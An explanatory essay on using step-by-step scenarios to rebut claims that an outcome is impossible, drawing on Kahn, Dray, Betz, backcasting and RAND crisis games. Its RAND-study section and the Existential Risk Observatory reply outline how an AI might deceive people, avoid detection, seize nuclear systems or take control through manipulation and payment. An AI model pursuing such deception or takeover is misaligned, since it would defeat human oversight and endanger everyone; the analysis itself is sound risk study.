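# Using scenarios to rebut claims about what is possible: building a pathway step by step, with treaties and shocks as steps

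## What it means to argue with a scenario

A scenario argument is a reply to the claim that an outcome cannot happen. The person replying describes a series of events leading from the present to that outcome, and asks the objector which event is impossible. Analysts of nuclear war made the method well known in the 1950s and 1960s, and people now use it in disputes about terrorism, energy, public health and artificial intelligence.

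Suppose that someone at a meeting on AI policy says: "The United States and China will never accept inspected limits on training the most capable AI systems." Training is the costly computation that produces such a system, and inspections would let each side check what the other was running. Somebody across the table answers that it could happen like this:

1. An AI system does serious damage in both countries.
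2. Both governments conclude that they share the danger.
3. They agree a temporary reciprocal halt.
4. A treaty with inspections enters into force.
5. The treaty survives its first alleged violation.

Someone can offer these steps as an illustration without predicting or recommending them. An objector who says the outcome could never happen then has to explain why a particular step could not occur, or show that the five could not all occur in the same world.

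The sentence about "never" is an impossibility claim, a statement that an outcome cannot happen or that no path leads to it from the present. The end state is the outcome whose possibility is in dispute, here a treaty with inspections that has survived a first accusation of cheating. A step is one event or decision on the way, and a complete step has an actor, a motive, a means and a date. Step 3 is still incomplete because it doesn't specify who proposes the halt, what each government hopes to gain, how either would know that the other had stopped, or when this happens. A scenario is a described sequence of hypothetical events from the starting point to the end state. The pathway is the scenario's steps in order, without the narrative detail.

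Specialists do not all use "scenario" in this way. Spaniol (2018), in *Defining scenario*, reports considerable confusion among scholars about the definition, which they admit. Hughes (2011), in *The Methodological Basis for Low Carbon Scenarios*, reviewed post-war practice for energy planners and found that some classifications include both "snapshot" scenarios, which describe a future moment, and "chain" scenarios, which follow events through time. A snapshot is little use against a claim that something is impossible, because it does not show how the future it describes came about. A vivid account of American inspectors walking through a Chinese data centre in 2035, for example, does not explain how they gained access.

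Possible, plausible and probable also mean different things. *The Year 2000* (1967), by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American research organisation, contains several lists of future technologies. *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (Muehlhauser, 2016) re-examines them. One list has ten "radical possibilities", which Kahn and Wiener considered possible only in the sense that they did not rule them out. They expected none of them by 2000, or perhaps ever. An event is plausible if it is credible given what people know. A local war that draws in larger powers is plausible, for example, because historians can point to several. An event is probable if it is more likely than not, or likely to some stated degree. Kahn and Wiener included "pervasive business use of computers" in a list of a hundred innovations they called probable before the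 end of the century. A scenario only has to be possible to rebut a claim that something cannot happen, but an implausible scenario will persuade few people.

### Kahn at RAND and the Hudson Institute

Kahn did his early work on nuclear strategy at RAND, which began in 1946 as an autonomous research organisation under exclusive contract to the US Air Force. Researchers there adapted military war games into crisis exercises, in which participants had to respond to a short sketch of a threatening situation. The U.S. Climate Change Science Program's *Global-Change Scenarios*, a guide to the method for environmental planners, traces the word "scenario" to film and theatre, where it means an outline with just enough detail to convey the plot and the characters. Hughes says Kahn often gets the credit for bringing the word into public policy. *On Thermonuclear War* (1960) had already made him notorious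 when he co-founded the Hudson Institute in 1961.

Many critics of that book objected to anyone writing in detail about fighting a nuclear war, rather than to the book's strategy. *In Defense of Thinking* (Kahn, 1962) answered that such a war might seem unthinkable, insane or highly unlikely, "but it is not impossible", and that people who wanted to avoid it had to study the risks. Kahn drew a comparison with Victorian England, where he wrote that forced prostitution continued after it had been suppressed on the Continent, partly because respectable people could not discuss it.

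Here Kahn goes from the possibility of an event to the need to study it without estimating how likely it is. Millett (2014), in *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios*, says that Kahn had no use for probabilities in his scenarios. Possibility alone would be a weak reason to study an event, since possible catastrophes are endless and analysts have limited time. But Kahn had other reasons too: the bombs existed, the United States had pledged to maintain them, and the harm would be enormous.

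Hughes describes Herman Kahn's approach as highly idiosyncratic and dependent on a quick mind and a huge memory for figures, and finds no clearly reproducible method in it. The closest thing to a method is a pair of questions in *The Year 2000*.

### The two questions, and what scenarios are for

Kahn and Wiener wanted a scenario to show how a hypothetical situation might come about, step by step, and what each actor could do at each step to prevent the process, divert it or help it along.

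Asking only the first question produces a single sequence of events, while asking the second adds branches for what else each party could do. At step 3 of the AI example, either government could refuse the halt, hold out for a shorter one, or sign and go on training in secret, while a third country could help by offering to host the talks. An objector's best reply will usually be one of these branches ("at that point Beijing walks away"), so a builder who has worked through the second question will already have considered it. If Beijing can choose to walk away, it can normally choose to stay, so the dispute is now about what a government would decide rather than what can happen. The economist Thomas Schelling took a similar approach to how a war might start by accident.

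The same book has a passage called "The Use of Scenarios", which Toffler (1972), in *The Futurists*, reprinted and the Hudson Institute has put online. In it Kahn and Wiener describe a scenario as an attempt to set out in some detail a hypothetical sequence of events that could lead plausibly to the situation in question. They list seven uses:

- Scenarios draw attention to a wider range of possibilities, and so weaken the habit of carrying the present over into the future.
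- They dramatise the possibilities on which they focus, though they may do little or nothing for the rest.
- They force the analyst to deal with details and dynamics that abstract discussion lets him avoid.
- They show psychological, social, economic, cultural, political and military factors acting on one another, including the influence of individual leaders.
- They can illustrate a principle that would get lost in a complicated and controversial real case.
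- They let analysts consider how real crises, such as Suez or Berlin, might have turned out otherwise.
- They serve as artificial case histories where actual cases are few.

The third use matters most for arguing about possibility. Kahn and Wiener observe that analysts examine no set of details because none seems especially worth examining, although a close look at even a few arbitrarily chosen cases can help a great deal. People often keep believing that something will never happen because nobody has worked through a version of it, even though nobody has disproved it either. The last use is also relevant to the AI example, because there is no past treaty on AI training to learn from.

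Kahn and Wiener regarded plausibility as a great virtue in a scenario. A scenario should start from a reasonable version of the present, and its decision-makers should act as informed readers would expect. But Kahn and Wiener also warned against keeping only to the most plausible or conventional course of events, because history often looks implausible in advance and sometimes even afterwards. Many sequences of events seem credible now only because they happened, and "a man who knew no history might not believe any" of them.

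The warning is sound but easy to take too far. It is a reason to distrust the feeling that a path is too strange to be real, but not a reason to favour any particular strange path, since for every bizarre sequence of events that occurred, a great many others did not.

### Dray's how-possibly explanation

Ten years before *The Year 2000*, the philosopher William Dray worked out what it takes to answer "that couldn't have happened", in the chapter *Explaining Why and Explaining How* (1957). He was writing about history, and arguing against the covering law theory, which holds that to explain an event is to show that it follows from general laws and the conditions of the time. Dray thought that some perfectly good explanations show much less than that.

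In his example, taken from a magazine, a radio announcer at a baseball game in Victoria, British Columbia, says that a long fly ball is about to hit high up on the fence, then reports that the centre fielder has caught it. Listeners who know that the fence is twenty feet high are baffled. The spectators could have told them that the fielder ran up the ladder of a scorekeeper's platform at the back of centre field.

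The listeners had a reason to think the catch impossible (fielders cannot jump twenty feet), and the ladder removes that reason. It does not explain why the fielder made the catch. He may have been in danger of a salary cut, and there may be statistics on how often fielders catch long balls, but the listeners were not asking about either. Dray called this explaining how-possibly. The explainer rebuts the presumption that the event could not have happened, by adding facts that leave no good reason for supposing so. Dray contrasted this with explaining why-necessarily, where the explainer shows that the event had to happen, against the presumption that it need not have.

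Dray held that the ladder fully answers the question the listeners asked, even though it supplies neither sufficient conditions nor a law. He granted that after a how-possibly answer it always makes sense to ask why the thing happened, while the reverse does not hold. But he argued that demanding sufficient conditions changes the question and doesn't show that the first answer was incomplete. A scenario argument needs the same defence, because people who began by claiming that something is impossible often complain that "you haven't shown that this would happen", which demands a why-necessarily explanation.

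Dray also noted that there are several kinds of possibility, including physical, logical, rational and moral. A man may refuse to believe that an avalanche has destroyed his usual resort, because he thinks those hills never get enough snow. The missing fact is that the winter was exceptionally severe. In human affairs the presumption is more often about what people with given aims would do. Dray cites the historian G. M. Trevelyan's account of the English Revolution of 1688–89. The revolution depended on a reconciliation of Tory and Whig that had looked impossible, and the missing fact was that James II had united the two parties against himself. The claim about the United States and China also rests on a presumption about what people would do. The objector thinks that neither government could find inspections worth accepting, not that inspections are physically impossible, and steps 1 and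 2 are meant to supply the missing facts.

Dray's account fits scenarios imperfectly in two ways. First, his listeners already had good grounds for believing in the catch, since the announcer was reliable, and the ladder was really there. In a scenario, no reliable source reports the outcome, and the steps that explain it are hypothetical. Steps 1 and 2 therefore need support of their own before they can remove anyone's doubt about step 4. Second, Dray separated how-possibly explanation from the ordinary historical narrative of how something came about, stage by stage, which he thought closer to explaining why. A scenario looks like such a narrative, but its force against an impossibility claim comes from the one or two steps that remove the objector's reason, and further stages add nothing if that reason remains.

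Showing that something is possible also differs from explaining how it is possible, and Lindsay Brainard's *How to Explain How-Possibly* (2020) requires any theory of such explanations to distinguish the two. A photograph of the fielder with the ball in his glove would prove that the catch was possible but leave the listeners as puzzled as before about how. Scenario arguments try to show that something is possible by explaining how it could happen, usually because there is no direct evidence such as a photograph.

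### Forecasts and planning scenarios

A forecaster says what will happen, or how likely it is, and the forecast can later be checked against events. Kahn and Wiener made some forecasts too, and wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of the estimates behind their hundred "probable" innovations. Muehlhauser reports that a later researcher, Richard Albright, had eight experts grade the list, and they judged about 45 per cent of it accurate. They rated the forecast of satellite broadcasts to the home well and that of human hibernation badly. Muehlhauser thinks Kahn and Wiener were probably overconfident, though he points out that many items were vaguely worded and that there is no rival forecast from the time for comparison.

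A scenario argument can't be judged by whether the outcome it describes happens. If 2050 arrives with no AI treaty, a five-step path to one may still have been possible in 2026. The argument fails if somebody shows that one of the steps could not have occurred, or that the steps are incompatible. If the treaty does come about, the arguer can't claim credit for predicting it, because he argued only that it was possible.

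Even "the most probable path" may be a poor forecast. Kahn and Wiener built a "surprise-free" projection, which extends current trends and seems less surprising than any other specific possibility. Their article in *Toward the Year 2000* (1967), an issue of the journal *Daedalus*, placed a "standard world" and several "canonical variations" around it. According to their book, as quoted by Muehlhauser, if a thousand things could happen, this projection might have a probability well under one in a hundred and still be more likely than any of the other 999.

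Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares only partly separate the claim that an outcome is possible from the claim that it is likely. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) tells one story of AI catastrophe. On the book's website, under *Why did you pick this setup?*, they explain that they set the story close to the present because that is easier to write, and that they are uncertain whether such a situation will arise soon. They do claim to predict the ending, because they think almost all pathways lead there, but they concede that they had no room for even ten stories. One story can support the claim that the ending is reachable, but the claim about almost all pathways needs a different kind of argument.

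Most people who encounter the word "scenario" at work do so in planning. Kahn defined a scenario as a hypothetical sequence of events from the present to the future. Millett dates the change in meaning to two corporate planners who approached Kahn, Ian Wilson of General Electric and Pierre Wack of Royal Dutch Shell, who both used the word for alternative future states instead. Planners typically prepare several scenarios at once. The U.S. Climate Change Science Program gives the usual range as two to seven, and writers most often propose three or four. The set represents uncertainty, so that a company or ministry can see how its decisions would fare in different futures. Each scenario must also be likely enough to deserve the attention of busy people.

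A single scenario is enough to rebut a claim that something is impossible, and if the claim is a literal "cannot", the scenario may be less likely than planners would require. It must, however, show how the outcome could be reached from the present. The closest planning technique is backcasting, in which analysts fix a future condition and then try to construct paths to it from the present, partly to find out whether it is feasible. Backcasters usually choose an end state that somebody wants to reach or avoid, whereas a scenario argument starts from the one the opponent says cannot happen.

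## Stating the claim and deciding what would refute it

People who call an outcome impossible usually do not say exactly what cannot happen or why. Anyone building a scenario to rebut them has to find out, because a scenario that addresses a different claim does not refute theirs.

The claim that "the United States and China will never accept inspected limits on training the most capable AI systems" is vague in several places. "Accept" could mean signing a treaty, bringing it into force or obeying it. The inspectors could be foreign officials visiting data centres, or each government could inspect its own. "The most capable" could refer to a fixed amount of computation or to whatever leads the field that year, and "never" could mean this decade or this century. If nobody settles these points beforehand, the person building the scenario can easily refute the claim with a treaty under which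 each country inspects itself, and the objector can reject any scenario by adding afterwards that he meant a treaty that works.

Both sides might agree beforehand on this version: "No sequence of events starting in October 2026 leads, by the end of 2045, to a treaty in force under which each country's inspectors visit the other's data centres, and which has survived an accusation of cheating." The wording is clumsy, but a scenario can refute it. The year 2045 is arbitrary, but including a date helps because such a treaty could easily be impossible by 2028 and still be possible later. A path that reaches the treaty before 2045 also refutes the claim that it can never happen, but failing to find one doesn't rule out a treaty after that date.

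Arguments about AI catastrophe often go wrong because the claim in dispute is unclear. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that some people use "doom" to mean human extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. Someone who says that AI doom is impossible may mean only that AI could not kill everyone. A scenario in which civilisation collapses but some people survive would not refute that claim.

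### Four claims behind "impossible"

People who call the same outcome impossible may have different reasons. They may think that it breaks a law of nature, that nobody has the means, that nobody would choose it, or that no path leads to it from the present. Scenarios are much more useful for rebutting some of these claims than others.

Ordinary heat pumps give out three units of heat for every unit of electricity they use. This doesn't violate the conservation of energy, because they move heat indoors from the outside air, so someone who cited that law to claim that no heater could do this would be wrong about what it forbids. Anyone who appeals to a law of nature should name the law and show that the outcome would break it. The answer has to come from physics, since no scenario can make an outcome possible if a law of nature forbids it. A story in which engineers perfect a device in 2031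 and sell it in 2033 does not answer the objection, because it assumes what the objector denies.

A claim that nobody has the means to do something is about equipment, money, knowledge and time, and it applies to a particular date, even if the speaker doesn't give one. According to Axios, the 2026 International AI Safety Report said that current systems could not cause humanity to lose control. They would have to become much better at planning over long periods, hiding their actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. This finding is about the systems of 2026, so anyone who uses it to claim that "AI can never escape human control" also needs to show that AI will never gain these abilities.

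Someone replying to the objection that the means are lacking can either point to the means in use somewhere or include a step in which somebody acquires them with the time and money available. If the objection is that inspectors could not tell whether a data centre was training a forbidden system or running a permitted one, the person replying has to describe a method for telling, not just write "inspectors verify compliance". The method has to work now or be one that engineers could develop before the treaty takes effect.

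Most people who doubt the AI treaty, however, doubt that either government would choose it. The relevant evidence is what the governments want and fear, what their domestic politics allow, and how they have behaved before. "They would never choose it" tends to mean that they would not choose it under present conditions, which a scenario can change. To keep "never", the objector has to hold that both governments would refuse even after an AI system had done serious damage in both countries, and past refusals are weaker evidence for that. The scenario's builder can't simply make the leaders change their minds. He has to supply a reason that these leaders would find sufficient, given their known aims, and it helps if leaders in a similar position once acted on a similar reason.

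Finally, someone could grant that inspections are physically possible, affordable and better for both countries than an unlimited race, and still say that no series of steps leads to them from the present. They might argue that neither government will stop first, because whichever does risks falling behind, or that the talks would take ten years and the technology will be beyond control in five. Scenarios suit this claim best, because to answer it the builder needs the steps in order, beginning with the world as it is, with each step starting from the situation the last one left.

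Objectors often switch between claiming that there is no means of doing something and claiming that the parties would not choose to do it. For example, when someone describes a workable method of inspection, an objector may reply that Beijing would never agree to it. The objector may well be right, but has dropped the claim about means for one about choice, and both sides should notice the change.

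### Political feasibility

Philosophers discuss the claims about choice and about paths as questions of political feasibility. In *Political Feasibility*, Pablo Gilabert and Holly Lawford-Smith (2012) start from the rough idea that a state of affairs is feasible if we could actually bring it about. Silva (2019) credits that article and a later essay by Lawford-Smith with starting a proper debate about feasibility, a word political philosophers had long used without examining it much.

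Bare possibility would be too easy a test. As Lawford-Smith (2011) pointed out, if "feasible" meant only conceptually or metaphysically possible, almost everything political philosophers propose would pass, including the schemes of anarchists, communists and utopians. But requiring an outcome to be likely would be too strict, since people sometimes bring about unlikely things.

Gilabert and Lawford-Smith distinguish two senses of "feasible". In the yes-or-no sense, an outcome is infeasible if a hard constraint rules it out. A hard constraint is a limit that holds in all circumstances, such as a law of logic or nature. In the other sense, feasibility comes in degrees. Soft constraints, such as institutions, economic conditions and culture, make an outcome harder to achieve, but they can change. For example, the United States Senate has to approve a treaty by a two-thirds majority, and in a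 given year the votes may not exist. This constraint is soft because elections change the Senate and a disaster can change senators' minds.

"Politically impossible" nearly always refers to soft constraints, which justify "very difficult" but not "never". The objector can reasonably reply that if the agreed claim runs only to 2045, a soft constraint that lasts until then has the same effect as a hard one, and that some institutions are very durable. But he then has to argue that the constraint will last, and the builder can try to describe what would end it.

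Much of the later literature measures degrees of feasibility by a conditional probability, the probability that the people concerned would succeed if they tried. This helps with questions about means and paths but is awkward for questions about whether people would choose to act. If Washington and Beijing seriously tried to set up inspections, they might well succeed, and the objector can agree with that while insisting that neither will ever try. Philosophers disagree about such cases. A man with a severe fear of heights might climb a ladder safely if he tried, yet be unable to make himself try, and it is not obvious whether climbing it is feasible for him. A scenario builder does not need to settle the matter, but he should treat the decision to try as a separate step. In the AI example this is step 3, the temporary halt, where he has to specify who proposes the halt and why they propose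 it then.

Whether people can reach an outcome is a separate question from whether it would last. A treaty that collapses at the first accusation of cheating was reachable but not stable. The AI example has a fifth step because many objectors would not count such a treaty as acceptance.

### What one path proves

"It can never happen" means that no path leads to the outcome, so one sound path refutes it. A path is sound if its steps can all happen together, in order, starting from the present, and if the outcome follows from them.

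In symbols, let E be the end state, let S₁ to Sₙ be the steps, and read ◇ as "it is possible that". The objector asserts ¬◇E, that E is not possible. The builder replies with two premises:

- ◇(S₁ ∧ S₂ ∧ … ∧ Sₙ): the steps could all happen in the same world.
- If S₁ to Sₙ all happen, so does E.

Because the second premise holds in every case and not just usually, ◇E follows and the objector is wrong. The argument does not show how likely E is. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of the academic literature, says that human extinction "may seem unlikely, but cannot be ruled out", and both parts of that can be true. Someone who retreats from "it can't happen" to "the chance is one in a thousand" has abandoned the first claim and made another, which a path alone cannot refute.

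Retreating from "impossible" to "unlikely" is often reasonable, because people say "impossible" about many things they merely wouldn't bet on. Someone who builds a scenario to refute the literal word is then refuting a claim the speaker didn't quite mean. Asking at the start whether the speaker means "never" or "hardly ever" saves time.

The first premise is that the steps are possible together, which is a stronger claim than that each is possible alone (◇A and ◇B do not entail ◇(A ∧ B)). For example, foreign inspectors could see every large training run in a country, and that country's army could train its largest systems in complete secrecy, but both cannot be true of the same country in the same year. The usual challenge, "tell me which step is impossible", can therefore be unfair, because the objector may truthfully answer that none of them is and still be right that the path fails.

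### Betz on possibility, and who has to prove what

The German philosopher Gregor Betz has worked since *What's the worst case?* (Betz, 2010) on how to show that a step is possible when it has not happened. The paper starts from the economist Frank Knight's distinction between certainty, risk (where we know the probabilities) and uncertainty (where we know only what is possible). Betz argues that for many systems, including the global climate, nobody can give reliable probabilities, so it matters how people justify their statements about what is possible.

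*Accounting for Possibilities in Decision Making* (Betz, 2016) calls a possibility verified when somebody has shown that it is consistent with background knowledge, and falsified when somebody has shown that it is inconsistent with it. Verifying a possibility does not mean showing that it is true or will happen. Many hypotheses have been stated but neither verified nor falsified, and there are others that nobody has thought of yet.

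Betz (2016), in *Fallacies in Scenario Reasoning*, gives an example of forgetting these last two groups. In its 2001 report, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) based its range of possible sea-level rise entirely on climate model simulations. Scientists knew that those models left out an important mechanism, the melting of the polar ice sheets. Larger rises were therefore unverified but not ruled out, yet the report's range excluded them. Betz calls this the verificationist fallacy, which is to treat whatever nobody has shown to be possible as impossible. After criticism from other scientists, the IPCC began to give upper bounds on the rise as well as the model projections.

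His other example is the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. Some people feared that it might create tiny, stable black holes that would eventually consume the Earth. The safety assessors answered that there was no consistent physical scenario in which such black holes were stable and drew in matter. Betz thinks that the collider is presumably safe but that this argument does not prove it, because ruling out the outcome requires refuting every possible scenario, and there might be a consistent one that nobody has written down.

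The assessors also had an argument that didn't require a list of scenarios. Cosmic rays have been causing collisions at least as energetic for billions of years, on the Earth and on other bodies, and those bodies are still there. If such collisions could destroy a planet by any mechanism, known or unknown, astronomers should see the results. A claim that something can never happen needs an argument of this form or a law that covers all the cases, because checking the scenarios that come to mind is not enough.

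Both sides therefore bear a burden of proof. Someone who says an outcome cannot happen must show that every path to it, including those nobody has described, conflicts with what we know, while someone who says it can happen must show that the steps of a path fit with what we know, separately and together. In many scenarios, nobody has refuted the steps, but nobody has carefully checked them either. Such a scenario shows that the objector has not established his "never", though not that it is false, so he should stop asserting it as a fact. Scenario builders like to claim more than this, but it is often all that the discussion needs.

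How much an unrefuted possibility should count depends on what it is used for. An engineer designing a sea wall should consider sea-level rises that nobody has ruled out, but a minister should not rely on an AI treaty merely because nobody has proved it impossible. Judgements about what is really possible can also change, because they rest on current knowledge. As Betz points out in *Accounting for Possibilities in Decision Making*, anyone who calls something really impossible is also claiming that the relevant knowledge is correct.

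For Betz, a simulation verifies that a result is possible only if the model's assumptions are jointly consistent with what scientists know. Betz doubts that climate, energy or economic models meet this standard, because they all contain assumptions that their makers know to be false. *Modeling the Possible*, a more recent collection, examines how modellers in fields from physics to economics justify claims of possibility. Taken literally, Betz's standard would leave almost nothing about human societies verified, since any description of a government simplifies it. A workable version would require only that the simplifications not matter to the result. If the AI treaty depends on each government being united, with no rival ministries and no companies lobbying, the scenario verifies nothing because it leaves out the main obstacle.

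### RAND's extinction study

In 2023 hundreds of AI researchers signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Sceptics often complained at the time that nobody had offered a concrete path to extinction. By September 2026 Axios had summarised two broad paths for general readers, in which people either turn very powerful AI into a weapon or lose control of it. The most systematic attempt to fill in the details and test them was *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, which Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon published in May 2025 at RAND, where Kahn had done his early work.

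Vermeer explained the project in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The team began as sceptics and stated their scepticism as the hypothesis that no scenario can be described in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat to humanity. They thought people were too adaptable, too numerous and too widely dispersed. Then they tried to prove themselves wrong by describing such a scenario.

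They deliberately chose a strict end state, the death of every human being or of so many that the species could not recover. A global catastrophe or the collapse of society did not count. Vermeer says a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species, and a disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive. The team asked only whether an AI could succeed if it tried to kill everyone, not whether it would try. This is the same conditional question philosophers ask about feasibility, and it limits the study to means and paths.

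They examined nuclear war, disease and climate change. They concluded that even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or so nuclear warheads, some people would most likely survive the blasts, fallout and nuclear winter. The warheads could not hit everyone or irradiate all the farmland, and the fires would put less ash into the air than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the report as finding no plausible way for AI to overcome the existing constraints and cause extinction by nuclear war.

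They were less sure about disease. Vermeer writes that an engineered pandemic could probably kill nearly everyone it reached, and that the main obstacle is that some communities would cut themselves off. An AI would have to find those people and kill them too. The report itself says that the authors could not determine whether this was a likely extinction risk but could not rule it out, so in Betz's terms the possibility is neither verified nor falsified.

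Ordinary global warming did not pass the team's test, because people could move as far as the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the atmosphere for centuries, and the team concluded that enough of them would make the whole Earth uninhabitable. The report calls this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis", but adds that AI's role is unclear. Because the hypothesis was about AI, refuting it would also require a pathway by which an AI causes the extinction, and the team had not found one.

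From these cases they drew four capabilities that an AI would need:

- It would need the objective of causing extinction.
- It would need control over the physical systems that create the threat.
- It would need to persuade or deceive people into helping, and to avoid detection for long enough.
- It would need to keep running without people to maintain it.

Vermeer says that an AI would need all four to succeed, though he thinks someone could plausibly build one with all four, perhaps without meaning to. The maintenance requirement shows why showing that each step is possible separately is not enough. An AI might be able to start a pandemic that kills most of humanity, and an AI might be able to hunt down isolated survivors for years afterwards. But the pandemic would also kill the people who run the power stations and data centres, so an AI that depended on them would probably stop working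 before it had finished.

Combining threats can also make extinction more likely. The Sociable reports that the authors accept that a pathogen might not have to be more than 99 per cent lethal if nuclear strikes then hit the surviving population centres, and that a smaller, disorganised humanity would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster. Showing that some people would survive either a nuclear war or a pandemic alone does not show that anyone would survive both.

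### The Existential Risk Observatory's reply

A month later the Existential Risk Observatory, which studies threats of human extinction, published a critical reply. It first objects that RAND gave no reason why a future AI should confine itself to these three threats. The Observatory thinks it is hopeless to predict what something far more intelligent than humans would do.

Betz made the same objection to the collider argument, and it is sound against anyone who takes the RAND study as proof that AI cannot cause extinction. But it does not supply a path to extinction. If nobody can predict what a superintelligent system would do, nobody can show that it would find one, so the possibility remains neither refuted nor verified.

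The Observatory mainly argues that the study tested the wrong route. People who seize power seldom kill everyone in the territory they want. The Netherlands surrendered after the bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which the reply says killed 1,150 people, about 0.01 per cent of the country's nine million. An AI might take control in a similar way, by showing its strength, manipulating opinion or paying people to do what it needs. It could then cause extinction by any means and over any length of time, if it wanted to. An AI would therefore have to do far less to take control than to kill everybody directly, and the Observatory considers loss of control the most important threat.

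The Dutch example shows how little killing it can take to make a country surrender, but not that extinction follows, since the Netherlands survived its occupation. The Observatory's argument also passes through a different end state, loss of control, and the path from there to extinction needs its own support. An AI in power would still need working machines and a way to maintain them once people were gone.

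Even so, the reply weakens RAND's list, because two of the obstacles on it apply to a sudden, secret attack and may not apply to a slow, open one. An AI that already ruled would not need to avoid detection or hurry. Isolated communities might survive a pandemic, but it is much less clear that they could survive for generations against a hostile power that controlled everything around them.

The Observatory also prefers the full report to Vermeer's article. It points out that the report treats as serious risks two ways AI might cause the use of nuclear weapons, by deceiving the people authorised to launch them or by gaining unauthorised control of the systems. The report leaves these out of the extinction category only because a nuclear war would probably leave survivors. The Observatory agrees with RAND on one point of method, that the study should examine what AI could do before what it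 would want.

The study gives good reasons to reject the claim that an AI could wipe out humanity with the world's present nuclear weapons alone, or by speeding up ordinary warming. It also counts against the idea that any of the three threats would kill everyone by accident, since the team found that an actor would have to pursue extinction deliberately and overcome serious constraints. And it undermines the team's opposite starting claim that people are too numerous and too scattered for anything to kill them all.

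Vermeer's analysis does not refute the claim that AI could cause human extinction, and he says himself that "it is not absurd to say it could". It leaves open other means, combinations of means, and a takeover that comes long before any killing. It does not address whether AI could destroy civilisation and leave a few million survivors, because its strict end state excludes that outcome. It also does not estimate how likely any of this is. Vermeer argues against halting AI development because people value its benefits too much to give them up for a highly uncertain catastrophe. That is a judgement about what risks are worth taking, and someone could accept every finding about nuclear weapons, disease and climate and still disagree with it.

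## Building the chain of steps

The RAND team could describe an uninhabitable Earth but not how an AI would bring it about, so they had an end state without a pathway. Anyone trying to fill a gap like that can work in this order:

1. Fix the end state and the date by which it has to happen.
2. Describe the present accurately.
3. Work forward from the present and backward from the end state until the two lines meet.
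4. Write out each step in full.
5. Mark the points where events could go another way.
6. Remove every step that the end state does not need.

The agreed wording of the claim sets the end state and its date. For the AI treaty, the claim runs to the end of 2045. The description of the present should cover whatever the steps must change, such as who owns the largest data centres, what each government can already see of the other's data centres, and who in each country could approve a treaty.

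deLeon (1973), in *Scenario Designs*, a RAND overview of how to write the opening of a crisis game, says that nothing ends a game as quickly as a scenario that is naive or gets its facts wrong. He also shows how the date limits the steps. Neither superpower was going to disarm unilaterally within three years, so anyone designing a game about how a disarmed superpower would rearm had to set it much further ahead.

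### Working backward from the end state

John Robinson introduced the word "backcasting" in *Energy backcasting* (1982). He proposed that energy analysts set a policy goal first and then work out how to meet it. According to *Back to the Future* (Damsø, Christensen and Kjær, 2014), Robinson credited Amory Lovins, who had used "backwards-looking analysis" in the 1970s to design what he called soft energy paths.

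Robinson's *Futures under glass* (1990) extended the method to environment and development problems over periods of 20 to 100 years. The analyst begins with objectives and turns them into goals, constraints and targets. The next steps are to describe the present system, specify the outside variables, build the scenario and examine its impacts.

Damsø and his co-authors applied a similar procedure to the Danish Region of Zealand. Their end state was an energy supply that would be entirely renewable and come entirely from within the region by 2050. The region's demand was 96 petajoules a year in 2008, and they expected it to reach 187 by 2050 if nobody intervened. They ruled out imported biomass because growing it can damage land use elsewhere, which left about 129 petajoules of renewable resources, 58 short of the expected demand. Savings and more efficient equipment could cut demand to 75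 petajoules, which the region could supply even with losses from converting one form of energy into another. Working back from 2050 therefore showed that the savings were essential to the path.

The calculation does not show who would make these savings. Damsø and colleagues acknowledge that the region has no significant formal authority over energy planning, so municipalities, utilities and state agencies would have to carry out the plan. Building a pathway backward from its goal often leaves this kind of gap, because the builder adds the steps required to reach the goal without asking whether anybody would take them.

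Sometimes the step is missing. A facilitator writing for the APF, an association of professional futurists, says that groups working backward describe the end state as if it had always existed, or jump from conspiring in a beer hall one year to seizing power the next. New Zealand's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (DPMC) warns in its guide that people can be too optimistic even when they work backward, and that the method does little for creative thinking. Wilson, Tansey and LeRoy (2006), in *Integrating Backcasting & Decision Analytic Approaches to Policy Formulation*, add that backcasts often connect only weakly to present policy, and that some analysts draw their "backcast" paths forward from the present, with the end-point in mind.

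In the AI example, the builder starts with the accusation of cheating. The treaty can survive it only if inspectors can visit the suspected site and both governments have a reason to stay in. Before that, the two sides need inspection methods they trust, and they are unlikely to trust methods they have never tried. A temporary halt would give them something limited to try those methods on. This is why step 3 is on the path, but it doesn't yet explain why either government would agree to the halt.

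### Working forward from the present

Crisis games instead work forward from an opening situation written by the designer. Teams play national governments, and their decisions move events on from there. A control team rules on the results of their moves, introduces chance events and plays the remaining countries. deLeon wants the opening to account for every major change between the present and the start of the game, so a designer who needs a revolution has to explain it. He advises against setting the game too near the present, because real events sometimes overtook RAND's first games, and against setting it so far ahead that players cannot imagine the conditions.

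The Pentagon's Director of Net Assessment asked RAND for scenarios that would broaden the range of official games. In response, *How Nuclear War Might Start* (Digby, Millot and Schwabe, 1988) sketched situations in the early twenty-first century in which conflict would break out or be likely. The scenarios had to allow for the politics and technology of that period, and several assume varying degrees of success for missile defence and new uses of stealth technology. A pathway that relies on an invention should likewise specify how well the invention works by the date of the step.

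Someone who builds a scenario only by working forward from the present may never reach the end state. *Politically unthinkable* (Michaels, 2024) quotes Thomas Schelling on the games he ran during the Berlin crisis of 1961. Schelling and his colleagues found it extremely difficult to write a believable story in which the two alliances reached nuclear war step by step "without doing foolish things on both sides". In one game, an uprising began in East Berlin and West German police rushed to help the rebels. Carl Kaysen, who took part, recalled that the players calmed the crisis whatever Schelling did to keep it going.

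This may mean that the path to nuclear war was hard to find, or only that people find it easier to stay calm in a game. deLeon quotes two RAND researchers who thought no game could reproduce the emotional surroundings of real decisions.

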